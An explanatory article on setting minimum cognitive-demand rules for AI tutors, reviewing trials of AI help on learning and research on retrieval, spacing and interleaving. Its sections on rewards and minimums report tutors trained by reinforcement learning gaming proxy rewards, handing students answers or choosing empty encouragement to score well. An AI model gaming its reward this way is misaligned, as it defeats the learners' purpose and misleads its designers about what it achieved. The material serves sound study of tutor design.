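# Setting a Minimum Cognitive Demand for AI Tutors

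## What a minimum-demand rule is

An AI tutor is a program that helps a person learn by setting tasks, answering questions and responding to the learner's work. A minimum-demand rule limits how much of the learner's thinking the tutor may take over. It sets a threshold below which the tutor may not let cognitive demand fall. Cognitive demand is the kind and amount of thinking that a task or exchange requires of the learner. The threshold can be a number or a description in words. Some researchers call this kind of rule a demand floor. A developer can build the rule into the tutor's software or write it into its instructions, and a government can ask for it in standards for school products, as England's does.

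In an example from *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks the tutor whether x is 2. A tutor without the rule replies that x is 5 and shows the working: 3x = 15, so x = 5. The reply is correct and clear, but it leaves the pupil nothing to do. A tutor with the rule asks the pupil to put 2 in place of x and check. The left side comes to 11, so the pupil discovers the mistake and also learns that 2 is too small.

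If the pupil now asks for the answer outright, the tutor without the rule supplies it. The rule forbids the tutor from finishing the pupil's own problem but still allows a good deal of help. The tutor might ask what would get rid of the 5, or solve 2x + 3 = 11 in full and then ask the pupil to return to the first equation. The threshold has to define exactly where help turns into finishing the problem.

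### Two kinds of tutor

The older kind is the adaptive system, which chooses the learner's next activity. *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* (VanLehn, 2006) describes these systems as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per task and picks the next task. The inner loop runs once per step within a task and gives hints and feedback. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, used in American high schools, responds to every step immediately, gives hints on request, and offers a hint unasked after two wrong steps in a row. The inner loop can also update a record of what the learner seems to know, which the outer loop then uses to choose the next task. Adaptive systems typically pick from moves that their designers wrote in advance, so someone can rate the demand of each move before any learner sees it.

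A language-model tutor holds a conversation and has no such list. The best-known example is study mode, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks guiding questions and gives hints instead of outright answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), this behaviour comes from system instructions, text that the developer supplies to the model to govern its replies, and the company accepted that this would cause some inconsistency and mistakes across conversations. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported that a student who demands the answer gets a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn. But the same student can switch the mode off mid-conversation, so it sets a minimum only for students who want one. In Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), ChatGPT's makers concede that people can use the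 ordinary version as an "answer machine".

A rule for a conversational tutor has to apply to sentences that nobody has seen before, and it has to cover a whole exchange, because a tutor that passes on its first reply may well fail on its fifth. Hazra and colleagues tested eleven language models and found pedagogical failures in 17.7% of single replies, against 77.8% in longer dialogues. They wrote those dialogues so that the student would push the tutor step by step towards a failure, so the second figure measures how models respond to pressure and is weak evidence about an average homework session.

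### Demand, difficulty and load

Difficulty is the chance of failing. In *Difficulty and Cognitive Complexity*, a set of training slides on writing test questions, Brophy (2018) counts a question as hard when fewer than 40% of students get it right. Cognitive load is the burden on working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. In *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity*, Chen, Paas and Sweller (2023) measure this load by counting the elements that a learner must process together because they depend on one another.

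Learning the symbols of the periodic table shows how difficulty and load differ from demand. The task is difficult because there are many symbols. Its load is low because a learner can memorise that Na stands for sodium without thinking about chlorine. Its demand is also low because it requires only recall. Norman Webb's Depth of Knowledge scale rates school tasks by the complexity of thinking they require, and it puts recall on the bottom level however many people fail. Webb (2023) gives the example of naming the 37th digit of pi in *An Inside Look at Webb's Depth of Knowledge*.

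A low-demand task can also impose enough load to fill a beginner's working memory. Chen and colleagues count 15 interacting elements for a novice solving 3x = 9, and fewer for someone who already knows the algebra. Yet solving the equation by a procedure the teacher has taught is on the bottom level of Webb's scale.

These distinctions matter because a tutor could appear to satisfy a carelessly worded rule without raising cognitive demand. Messier numbers raise difficulty and a muddled explanation raises load, but neither gives the pupil more algebra to think about. Brcic and Frljic (2026) argue much the same about effort in *The Effortless Trap*, saying that busywork takes effort and teaches nothing, so the effort that needs protecting is effort on the skill the learner is trying to build.

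In tutoring, the demand of a task also changes with what the tutor has already said. Solving 3x + 5 = 20 takes some reasoning until the working appears on the screen, after which the student only has to copy it. A rating of the printed problem alone would miss this change, so the definition above covers the exchange as well as the task.

### Practice performance and learning

In the psychology of memory, learning means relatively permanent changes in knowledge or behaviour that support retention and transfer to new situations. Performance means what an observer can measure during practice or immediately afterwards. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which the two differ, and in which one sometimes improves while the other gets worse.

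In 1930 Tolman and Honzik ran the classic experiment on learning without performance. They put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once food appeared, its errors dropped almost at once to the level of the group that had always had it. The third group had been learning the maze before day 11, even though this couldn't be seen in its error counts.

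Practice scores can mislead in the other direction too. In Stelmach's 1969 study of ladder climbing, people who rested more than they practised climbed more rungs during training than people who got little rest. On a delayed test, the group with little rest had caught up. A trainer going by the practice scores would have chosen the longer rests, which gave no lasting advantage.

With an AI tutor, the gap arises mainly because a practice score measures the learner together with whatever help is available, so the score may fall when the help is removed. Brcic and Frljic summarise a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better while they had it. On a later exam that everyone sat alone, they scored about 17% worse than students who had practised with no tool. Learners' own impressions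 are a poor safeguard, since Soderstrom and Bjork found that people tend to mistake good practice performance for learning and can come to prefer the conditions that teach them less.

So the evidence that counts comes from an unaided test, which learners take later and without the tutor. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) shows what goes wrong when the test is not really unaided. The paper describes training language-model tutors by having them teach a simulated student, itself a language model. An earlier training method had tested such a student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view, so the easiest way for a tutor to produce "learning" was to state the answer. Macina and colleagues instead gave the student a new variant of the problem and hid everything the tutor had written, leaving only the student's own turns. Their student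 is a fixed model that retains nothing beyond the text in front of it, so its gains are no evidence about children. But the design is right to use a new problem and remove the tutor's help.

### Policy, reward, constraint and mastery estimate

Much of the research on demand floors comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns which ones earn a high score. The score is called the reward. The policy chooses the tutor's next move based on the information the system has about the learner. A constraint is a condition the policy must meet, even if ignoring it would earn more reward.

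Designers would like to reward learning, but learning only becomes visible later. Platforms therefore tend to reward signals they can observe at once, such as completed tasks, correct answers or session length (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026, *MC-CPO*). Such a stand-in is called a proxy reward. When a tutor scores well on a proxy while defeating its purpose, researchers call this reward hacking.

A mastery estimate is the system's running guess at how well the learner knows a concept. One common method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, treats it as a probability and revises it after each answer. Suppose the system gives a pupil a 0.4 chance of knowing how to subtract from both sides. Suppose also that pupils who know this answer correctly 90% of the time, and that pupils who don't know it guess right 20% of the time. After one correct answer the estimate becomes

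(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.

The full method then adds a little for the chance that the pupil learned something from the attempt. Suppose instead that the tutor had displayed the answer. Pupils who don't know the step can copy the answer as reliably as pupils who do, so the two success rates are equal and the estimate should stay at 0.4. A system that ignores the help will still raise it to 0.75. A mastery estimate therefore depends on the quality of the practice behind it and cannot replace the unaided test.

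The most direct evidence that proxies diverge from learning on real platforms comes from Olukola and Rahimi. Across more than 21 million interactions, they found engagement without any gain in mastery in 26.5% of cases on Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese learning site, and in 3.1% on a Chinese mathematics platform. The gap is so wide that the platform, or the way it records engagement and mastery, must matter a great deal. Neither figure shows that a tutor's choices were the cause.

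### Why some researchers call lost learning a safety matter

Tests of AI safety usually look for content that is toxic, biased, illegal or physically dangerous, so a tutor's reply of "x is 5" passes all of them. Hazra and colleagues argue that the main risk in tutoring is help that undermines the learner's effort, judgement and independence. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, define educational safety as the extent to which a tutor avoids making lasting misconceptions, misplaced confidence and over-reliance more likely.

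They also address the obvious objection that a tutor which agrees too readily is merely a poor product. According to this objection, better prompts and existing accuracy tests would fix the problem, and stretching the word "safety" to cover it would weaken the term. They reply that learners trust a tutor and seldom check it, so an error it endorses can persist. They also limit their claim to one failure, in which a tutor has reason to correct a false belief but backs down because the student presses it.

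The answer works better for false beliefs than for lost effort. A tutor that solves the pupil's equation has said nothing false and may have faced no pressure, so the narrow charge doesn't cover it. But it also passes every accuracy test, which suggests that accuracy tests are not enough. The underlying worry still applies, because a learner who feels well taught will find it hard to notice what is missing. In practice, the safety label matters mostly because it changes what a developer must do. Companies routinely trade quality against cost and customer satisfaction, but a safety limit is supposed to hold regardless of what they would gain by relaxing it.

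### A minimum and a target

Under a minimum, the tutor may not let cognitive demand fall below a set level, whatever it would gain in return. If the designer instead treats demand as a target, adding it to the reward with some weight, the tutor can give up demand whenever it gains enough of something else.

Two experiments suggest that the difference matters. *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) reports a simulation in which one tutor's reward gave mastery a weight of 50% and engagement 30%. Although mastery had the largest weight, the tutor chose plain encouragement for 32.6% of its moves, which in this simulation pleased learners but taught them nothing. A tutor rewarded only for engagement chose it less often, for 25.8% of its moves. The paper also tests a numerical minimum as a remedy.

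In the other experiment, on conversational tutors, Macina and colleagues replaced the earlier method's adjustable penalty for giving answers away with a pass-or-fail gate. A dialogue fails if the tutor gives away the solution or leaves the student only a trivial step, and a failed dialogue is penalized however much the simulated student gained. A second gate fails any dialogue in which the tutor says something false. When they removed the gates and kept the strict test with the tutor's words hidden, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, and the student's gain was the same. Giving away the solution no longer raised the tutor's reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training did not remove the behavior. A tutor therefore needs a rule against doing the student's work as well as a good measure of learning.

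Some minimums are stricter than others. The gate works during training and relies on another language model to recognise a handover. It discourages handovers, but they can still happen once real pupils use the tutor. An adaptive system can instead remove forbidden moves before the policy chooses, as Olukola and Rahimi do for topics whose prerequisites the learner has not mastered. A designer can also apply the minimum to an average over several moves, which allows a kind word or a short explanation between harder tasks.

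A minimum does not specify what good teaching above it looks like. Olukola and Rahimi point out that a tutor could meet the minimum by setting hard exercises on topics the learner has already mastered, and the learner would make no progress. A minimum also does not imply that more demand is always better, as a reward for demand would. A pupil who has never seen an equation may need the worked solution that a more advanced pupil should not get.

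## Establishing the harm the rule should prevent

A minimum-demand rule withholds help that learners have asked for, so whoever proposes one should name the harm it prevents. Good evidence is scarce. *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI* (Riley, 2026) cites a Stanford review of more than 800 studies of AI in education, only 20 of which gave credible evidence of cause and effect. The most useful studies randomly assign learners to use AI or not, then test everyone without it. Most report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. A loss of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of a group to about the 42nd percentile.

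### Copied answers

The high-school trial in which chatbot users scored 17% worse on their exam took place in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. Some classes had only their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then sat a closed-book exam alone. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

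*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the study's preprint, reports scores on a scale from 0 to 1. During practice sessions, students with only their books averaged 0.28. GPT Base raised that by 0.14 and GPT Tutor by 0.36. On the exam, students who had practised with books averaged 0.32. The GPT Base students scored 0.054 lower, a drop of 17%, or about 0.2 SD. The GPT Tutor students scored 0.004 lower, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so GPT Tutor may still have done a little harm. It showed no benefit on the exam, despite more than doubling practice scores.

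Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the loss, that students copied GPT Base's answers or that they picked up bad methods from its mistakes. Copying fits the evidence better. The most common message to GPT Base was a request for the answer. Its arithmetic errors also hurt practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although a student who followed the working could have caught the arithmetic errors. GPT Base was often wrong. The researchers asked it ten times for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. But if students had picked up bad methods from it, they should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through faulty reasoning, and the researchers found no sign of that. If copying caused the loss, a more accurate chatbot would probably have done the same harm.

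This is the harm that a minimum-demand rule targets most directly. GPT Tutor already had such a rule in its instructions. It was never to give the full solution and had to ask for the student's own work before helping, though its hints could include the next step. It is less clear how much the rule helped, because GPT Tutor also had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, which GPT Base lacked. A comparison with a tutor that had the correct solutions and gave them out freely would settle this, but no class used one.

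### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistance also reduces people's willingness to keep trying. They recruited 1,222 people online in the United States for three experiments of about 15 minutes each.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Researchers randomly gave some of them a GPT-5 assistant that had the solutions to the first 12 problems and provided them on request. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The people who had been given the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so skipping a problem is a fair sign of giving up.

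Those gaps are probably too wide. The researchers left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could solve three by copying its answers. In all, the researchers dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more people who were weak at math in the AI group. In the second experiment, with 667 people, they fixed this by using a pretest without AI to decide whom to leave out. The gap in problems solved shrank to 0.20 SD, with 71% solved by people who had had AI and 77% by those who hadn't. The gap in skipping (10% against 7%) was small enough to be chance. In the third experiment, 201 people answered reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college-admission test. Those who had had AI answered 76% correctly, against 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, against 1%.

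The drop in unaided scores appears in all three experiments, but the evidence on giving up is less consistent. All the tests came immediately after participants lost access to the AI, so nobody knows whether the effect outlasts the session. Participants could already do basic fractions, so the AI may have reduced their patience more than their knowledge. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes ordinary effort feel like hard work.

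The second experiment offers tentative evidence that a minimum-demand rule would help. Of the people with AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, nearly the same as people without AI, and skipped only 5%. These groups had done about equally well on the pretest. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who like hints may be the ones who persist anyway. A rule would impose hints on people who wanted answers, which the experiment did not test. Liu, Christian and colleagues call it an open question whether a tutor that asks guiding questions would preserve persistence. They expect such measures to help only slightly, because AI makes it so tempting to hand work over.

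### Work left undone elsewhere in the course

At the University of Maryland, the largest effect of an AI tutor appeared outside students' conversations with it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates in the autumn of 2025. They randomly assigned 30 instructors either to add the tutor to their course site or to teach without it. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials chosen by the instructor, who could set it to explain things directly or to tutor. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, the university wanted this test before offering the tool to all 40,000 of its students.

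In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD. When the researchers included courses they could match only with similar ones, the loss was 0.29 SD, with weaker evidence. The estimates are less certain than the number of students suggests because only 30 instructors were randomly assigned. Participation on the course site, which includes activities such as discussion posts, submitted assignments and quizzes, fell much further, by 0.90 SD. Grades fell more than twice as much for students who were the first in their family to attend college as for other students.

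Most courses give marks for handing work in, so part of the fall in final grades may reflect assignments and quizzes that students skipped rather than a change in what they could do unaided.

A minimum-demand rule would do little about this, because a student can have a demanding exchange with a tutor and still never post in the class discussion. The rule might have changed some of the tutor's replies. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that 73.8% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. But the larger category includes both requests for solutions and simple factual questions, which may involve no effort to protect. Getting students back to the quizzes and discussions requires changes to the course, such as making them compulsory.

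### Homework in a Chinese county

The trials above lasted from 15 minutes to a semester. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary students in one county in central China. The students chose for themselves whether to use AI and which apps to use, and about 80% had started by June 2025. The study used difference-in-differences, which compared the change in students' scores after they started using AI with the change over the same months among students who never started. Six months after students took up AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, but their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

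These are percentages of the average score of students who were not yet using AI, which Strömberg and colleagues set at 100. A fall of 20% therefore means a fall from about 100 to about 80, not that a fifth of the students did worse or that students lost a fifth of what they knew.

The paper reports an average loss among all AI users of 7% on both the high-school and college entrance exams. It also reports losses of 24% on the high-school exam and 18% on the college exam, which Riley misreads as the fall in overall performance. These larger losses apply only to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, and few had, since AI use in the county stayed low throughout 2023.

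Strömberg and colleagues point out that their 20% loss in China is close to the 17% loss in Turkey, but the two differ widely in standard deviations, at 1.4 SD in China and 0.2 SD in Turkey. This is because the Chinese scores cluster much more tightly around their average, partly because each student's marks were averaged over seven to nine subjects. Measured against the spread within a single subject, the Chinese loss is roughly 0.7 SD, still more than three times the Turkish one.

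Because students were not randomly assigned to use AI, something else in their lives may have changed when they started. A teenager who loses interest in school, for example, might start using AI and stop studying in the same month. The researchers reply that the two groups' scores moved together until the AI users started, and that only five non-users ever had so steep a fall. This is good evidence that the effect is not entirely an illusion, but a smaller bias could still remain. The starting dates also come from the students' own reports. And because students sit an entrance exam only once or twice, those results can't be checked against a series of earlier scores. The Decoder reports that students who used AI for up to an hour a week lost about 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%, but the students also chose how many hours to use it.

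The design also cannot show what effect a particular kind of tutor would have. The best clue is homework time. About 81% of AI users finished faster than the fastest non-users and still got high marks, which suggests they were copying. AI users who spent as much time on homework as non-users got similar exam results. If skipped effort is the cause, a minimum-demand rule is the right sort of remedy, but it would have to apply to the general-purpose apps these students used, such as Doubao and DeepSeek, because a school that buys a strict tutor does not change those apps.

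### Trials in which AI help raised scores

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, pooled 14 studies by other researchers and found an average learning gain of 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. For comparison, they cite a review of 747 education trials in which the median effect was 0.10 SD.

Their own experiment complicates the case for a demand floor, because students given an AI without guardrails scored higher on later tests without it. At Middlebury College in Vermont, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They were randomly assigned to work with or without access to ChatGPT. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had had access scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher. Cheating may account for some of this,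 as more students in the AI group broke the test rules. Excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. On a test a week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was still 3.9 points (0.21 SD) ahead, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At that follow-up, the AI group also wrote better essays without any help, by 0.24 SD.

Free access probably helped here and hurt in Turkey because the tests measured different things. The Turkish exam tested the same procedure as the practice problems, so students who copied answers skipped the work they needed to do. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts, and students used ChatGPT most often to have concepts explained. They spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. The two groups also studied for the same amount of time on average, whereas the Chinese students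 used AI to finish early.

Contractor and Reyes describe the trade-off with a small model. A student learns both from research, meaning reading and searching, and from writing. AI used as a tutor makes research teach more. AI that writes the essay removes a reason to make an effort, because the student's knowledge no longer affects the essay's quality. With all the model's other quantities set to 1, as the authors do for illustration, the knowledge a student ends up with is

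K = (2 − m) × [(1 + t)² + 1] + (1 − m).

Here t is the extra return that AI adds to research, and m is 1 if the AI writes the essay and 0 if the student does. Without AI, both are zero and K is 5. If AI makes research 50% more productive (t = 0.5), K rises to 7.5 if the student still writes the essay and falls to 3.25 if the AI writes it. A minimum-demand rule holds m at 0, provided the student doesn't give up or take the essay to another tool. A rule so strict that the tutor could no longer explain things would also push t towards zero and lose the gain in K.

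The Middlebury logs are loosely consistent with this. Most AI users (61%) worked with ChatGPT, and only 9% had it do the work for them. In the first session, these 9% submitted better essays than students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later. As in the fractions experiment, students chose how to use the tool, so the result may reflect differences between the students.

Other trials tested tutors designed to teach. In a Harvard physics course, Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, in which students work on problems together while the teacher gives feedback. According to Brcic and Frljic, the AI group learned more than twice as much in less time. Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that the course was already "very, very well taught". According to The Hechinger Report, the tutor was instructed to keep its messages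 short, give one step at a time, and encourage students to try for themselves before it revealed the answer.

Those instructions set a lower minimum than GPT Tutor's, since the Harvard tutor eventually gave the answer. They may have contributed to the result, but a comparison with a class cannot show that, because the tutor and the class also differed in pace, privacy and much else. Harvard physics students may also need little pressure to do their own thinking.

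Two trials in British schools have had encouraging results. In one, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), pupils preparing for GCSE science, the exams that English pupils take at about 16, revised either with an AI tutor called Medly or in their usual way. The Medly group averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the other group 11.39, a gain of 0.33 standard deviations. However, only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the last, and dropout was higher in the group without Medly (33.2% against 27.7%). If the pupils who dropped out differed between the groups, the true gain could be smaller or larger.

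*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the other trial, in which 165 pupils at five secondary schools got help with mathematics by chat. Pupils with the AI tutor did at least as well as pupils with human tutors on every measure. But a human tutor read each of the AI's messages before it was sent, and changed at most a character or two in 76.4% of them. The tutor could therefore stop a message that gave too much away, a safeguard that few pupils will have at home.

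*StudentBench* (2026) also reports that students preparing for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, gained as much from AI tutors as from human tutors. The tutors could see a student's mistakes on the first test but never the questions on the second, so they could not coach students on the answers. Fairly simple help can work too. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people in which mathematics hints written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% with no help.

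None of these trials compared two versions of one tutor that differed only in how much thinking they left to the learner. They do show that people can learn from AI help, sometimes with no minimum demand at all. The case for a rule therefore rests on the narrower situation in which the tutor does what the learner is supposed to be practising, rather than on AI help being harmful in general.

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland study, also led a study of Arizona middle schools that bears on the same problem. Barshay reports that 6,000 pupils had access to Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor, during the 2025–26 school year. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on the state's year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study was not a randomised trial, so keener pupils may have both practised more and scored better.

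Half the pupils reached two problems a week, which may be the more telling result, since educational software often gets only about 5% of students to use it as intended. Teachers chose and assigned the Goblins problems, so using the tutor was part of the coursework. At Maryland the tutor was offered alongside the coursework, and students who used it participated less in the rest of the course. If offering it that way caused the drop in participation, building the tutor into assigned work is more likely to help than making its replies more demanding.

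## Choosing which difficulties to protect

In the Turkish trial, students who copied a chatbot's answers skipped practice they needed. But a tutor that preserved all effort would also preserve confusing instructions and pointless repetition, so anyone writing a minimum-demand rule must decide which effort produces learning. The best-known account comes from Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles. Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulty" in 1994 for a condition that makes practice harder but improves later retention or transfer. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) stresses the word "desirable" because many difficulties don't help the learner during practice or afterwards.

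### Why an easy retrieval adds little

Bjork and Bjork describe each item in memory as having two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned the item and how richly it connects to related knowledge. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it right now, with the cues at hand. *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction* (Bjork and Bjork, 2023) illustrates the difference with everyday memories. The address of a shop someone visited for the first time this morning has high retrieval strength but very little storage strength. The name of a best friend from primary school, long out of touch, has high storage strength but may be almost impossible to recall. An address where someone has lived for years is high in both.

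Retrieval strength alone determines what a learner can do at a given moment, and it fades as time passes and the surroundings change. In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, Bjork and Bjork (2020) assume that storage strength never fades. Studying or recalling an item raises both strengths, by amounts that depend on their current levels. For tutors, the most important rule they set out is that the higher the retrieval strength at the time, the smaller the gain in storage strength. Some forgetting therefore makes the next retrieval more valuable.

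Suppose a tutor shows a pupil how to remove the 5 from 3x + 5 = 20, then immediately asks for the first step in solving 2x + 7 = 15. The pupil correctly says to subtract 7. Because the method is still on the screen and fresh in the pupil's mind, retrieval strength is near its peak and the correct answer adds almost nothing to storage strength. If the tutor asks a similar question a week later, the pupil has to reconstruct the method, and succeeding adds much more. If the pupil has forgotten too much to make progress, the tutor will have to teach the step again.

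Retrieval is especially likely to be easy in a chat window, because everything the tutor has written stays in view. A tutor can ask a question in every reply without requiring the pupil to remember anything.

Researchers can't observe storage strength directly, so they infer it from a later test or from how quickly a person relearns something. The theory explains why certain difficulties might help, but the evidence for protecting any of them comes from experiments that compare ways of practising.

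### Retrieval practice

In retrieval practice, the learner tries to recall something instead of rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) gave 120 undergraduates two short passages. Each student read one passage twice, for seven minutes each time. They read the other once for seven minutes, then spent seven minutes writing down everything they could remember, without feedback. Students tested five minutes later recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the other. Those tested a week later recalled more of the passage they had practised recalling (56%) than of the one they had reread (42%).

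A second experiment, with 180 students, rules out the idea that recall tests help only by giving people another look at the material. One group read a passage about 14 times over four periods. Another read it three or four times in one period, then took three recall tests. A week later, the first group remembered 40% of the passage and the second 61%.

Classroom studies also favour retrieval practice, though the size of the benefit depends heavily on what it is compared with. *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) pooled 222 studies with 48,478 students and found that quizzes raised achievement by 0.50 SD. But Murray, Horner and Göbel, in *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice*, point out that only two of its 14 studies on mathematics or statistics compared testing with restudying. The others compared it with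 alternatives such as fewer questions or no further activity. A comparison with no activity can't show a tutor's designer whether a question teaches more than an explanation would. When Murray and colleagues pooled the seven mathematics studies that did compare testing with restudying, the advantage of testing was 0.18 SD, with a margin of error that included zero.

*Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) covers only primary and secondary schools. Practice tests raised achievement by 0.22 SD over no practice tests in studies that compared different students, and by 0.46 SD in studies that compared the same students with and without them. The benefit seemed smaller when the alternative was another active form of learning or when the material was complex. Replacing explanations with questions in a school mathematics tutor would probably raise achievement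 by closer to 0.2 SD than 0.5 SD.

Retrieval practice can also help learners use knowledge in new ways. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* cites a pooled effect of 0.40 SD on transfer. So a rule that protects recall doesn't have to limit a tutor to drilling facts.

### Spacing

Spacing splits a fixed amount of practice across sessions. Rohrer and Taylor (2006), in *The Effects of Overlearning and Distributed Practise*, taught undergraduates to calculate how many different orderings a sequence of letters has (abbbcc, for example, has 60). One group solved ten problems in a single session, and another solved five and then five more a week later. On the last five problems, the single-session group scored 94% and the spaced group 85%, presumably because the spaced group had forgotten some of the method. One week after their last practice, the groups did about equally well,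 but after four weeks the single-session group scored 32% and the spaced group 64%.

The best gap before reviewing depends on how long the learner needs to remember. In *Spacing Effects in Learning*, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008) taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts, such as which European country eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway). People reviewed the facts after a gap of a few minutes to 105 days, then took a final test between a week and almost a year later. For each delay between review and test, the table gives the best gap tested and how much it improved recall compared with reviewing immediately.

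| Time from review to final test | Best gap before review | Improvement in recall |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 77% |

Lengthening the gap before review helped up to a point and then did harm. A three-week gap was too long when the final test came a week after the review, but about right when the test came almost a year after it.

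Distributed practice has a substantial average benefit in classrooms, but the results vary widely. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, pooled 22 reports covering more than 3,000 students and found an advantage of 0.54 SD, with a margin of error from 0.31 to 0.77. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, which may have inflated the average. Primary schools produced the most results favouring practice all at once. No study tested students more than 42 days later, so the evidence doesn't extend to remembering from one school year to the next.

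Murray and colleagues found a smaller advantage for spacing in mathematics, of 0.28 SD, or 0.24 SD when teachers had built the spacing into a course. Courses that space practice usually mix old topics with new ones, so some of that gain may come from the mixing.

### Interleaving

Interleaving means mixing different kinds of problem instead of finishing all of one kind before starting the next (blocking). Bjork and Bjork describe a 2007 experiment in which people learned formulas for the volumes of unusual solids, such as a cone with its top cut off. A week later, those who had practised on mixed problems solved 63% of new ones, compared with 20% for those who had practised one solid at a time.

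When every problem on a page needs the same formula, the learner never has to decide which formula to use. Mixed problems require that decision each time, as an exam does. Mixing also makes it easier to notice how the problems differ and makes the learner recall each method after using another.

A 1979 experiment on physical skill suggests that the benefit of practising in random order depends on the final test. Shea and Morgan had people practise three patterns of arm movement, knocking down small barriers in a set order, 18 times each. One group practised one pattern at a time, and the other practised the patterns in random order. Ten days later, some people from each group took a test that presented the patterns in random order. Those who had practised in random order did far better than those who had practised one pattern at a time, who seemed to have learned almost nothing. When the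 test covered one pattern at a time, the two groups did almost equally well.

Murray and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Brunmair and Richter that found interleaving had an advantage of 0.34 SD in mathematics. The Bjorks report that Doug Rohrer found strong support for mixed practice in school mathematics classes, although most workbooks still group problems by type. The evidence is less encouraging for some other subjects. Hendrick (2026), in *The Monthly Dispatch*, describes a study of 376 upper secondary students learning complex physics, in which interleaving alone brought no improvement.

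A tutor can cancel the benefit of interleaving different types of problem by telling the pupil which method to use. If the tutor introduces a triangle problem with "Let's use Pythagoras' theorem here", the pupil still has to do the arithmetic but no longer has to choose the method. A rule that only bans giving completed solutions would allow this, although choosing the method may have been the reason for mixing the problems.

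### Generation

Generation means producing an answer, a solution or a procedure instead of receiving it. In a simple laboratory version, some people read the pair "hot–cold" while others see "hot–c___" and supply the missing word. Unlike retrieval practice, generation does not require the learner to have studied the pair before. The two overlap in tutoring, where a pupil who works out the next line of an equation is partly remembering a method and partly constructing something new.

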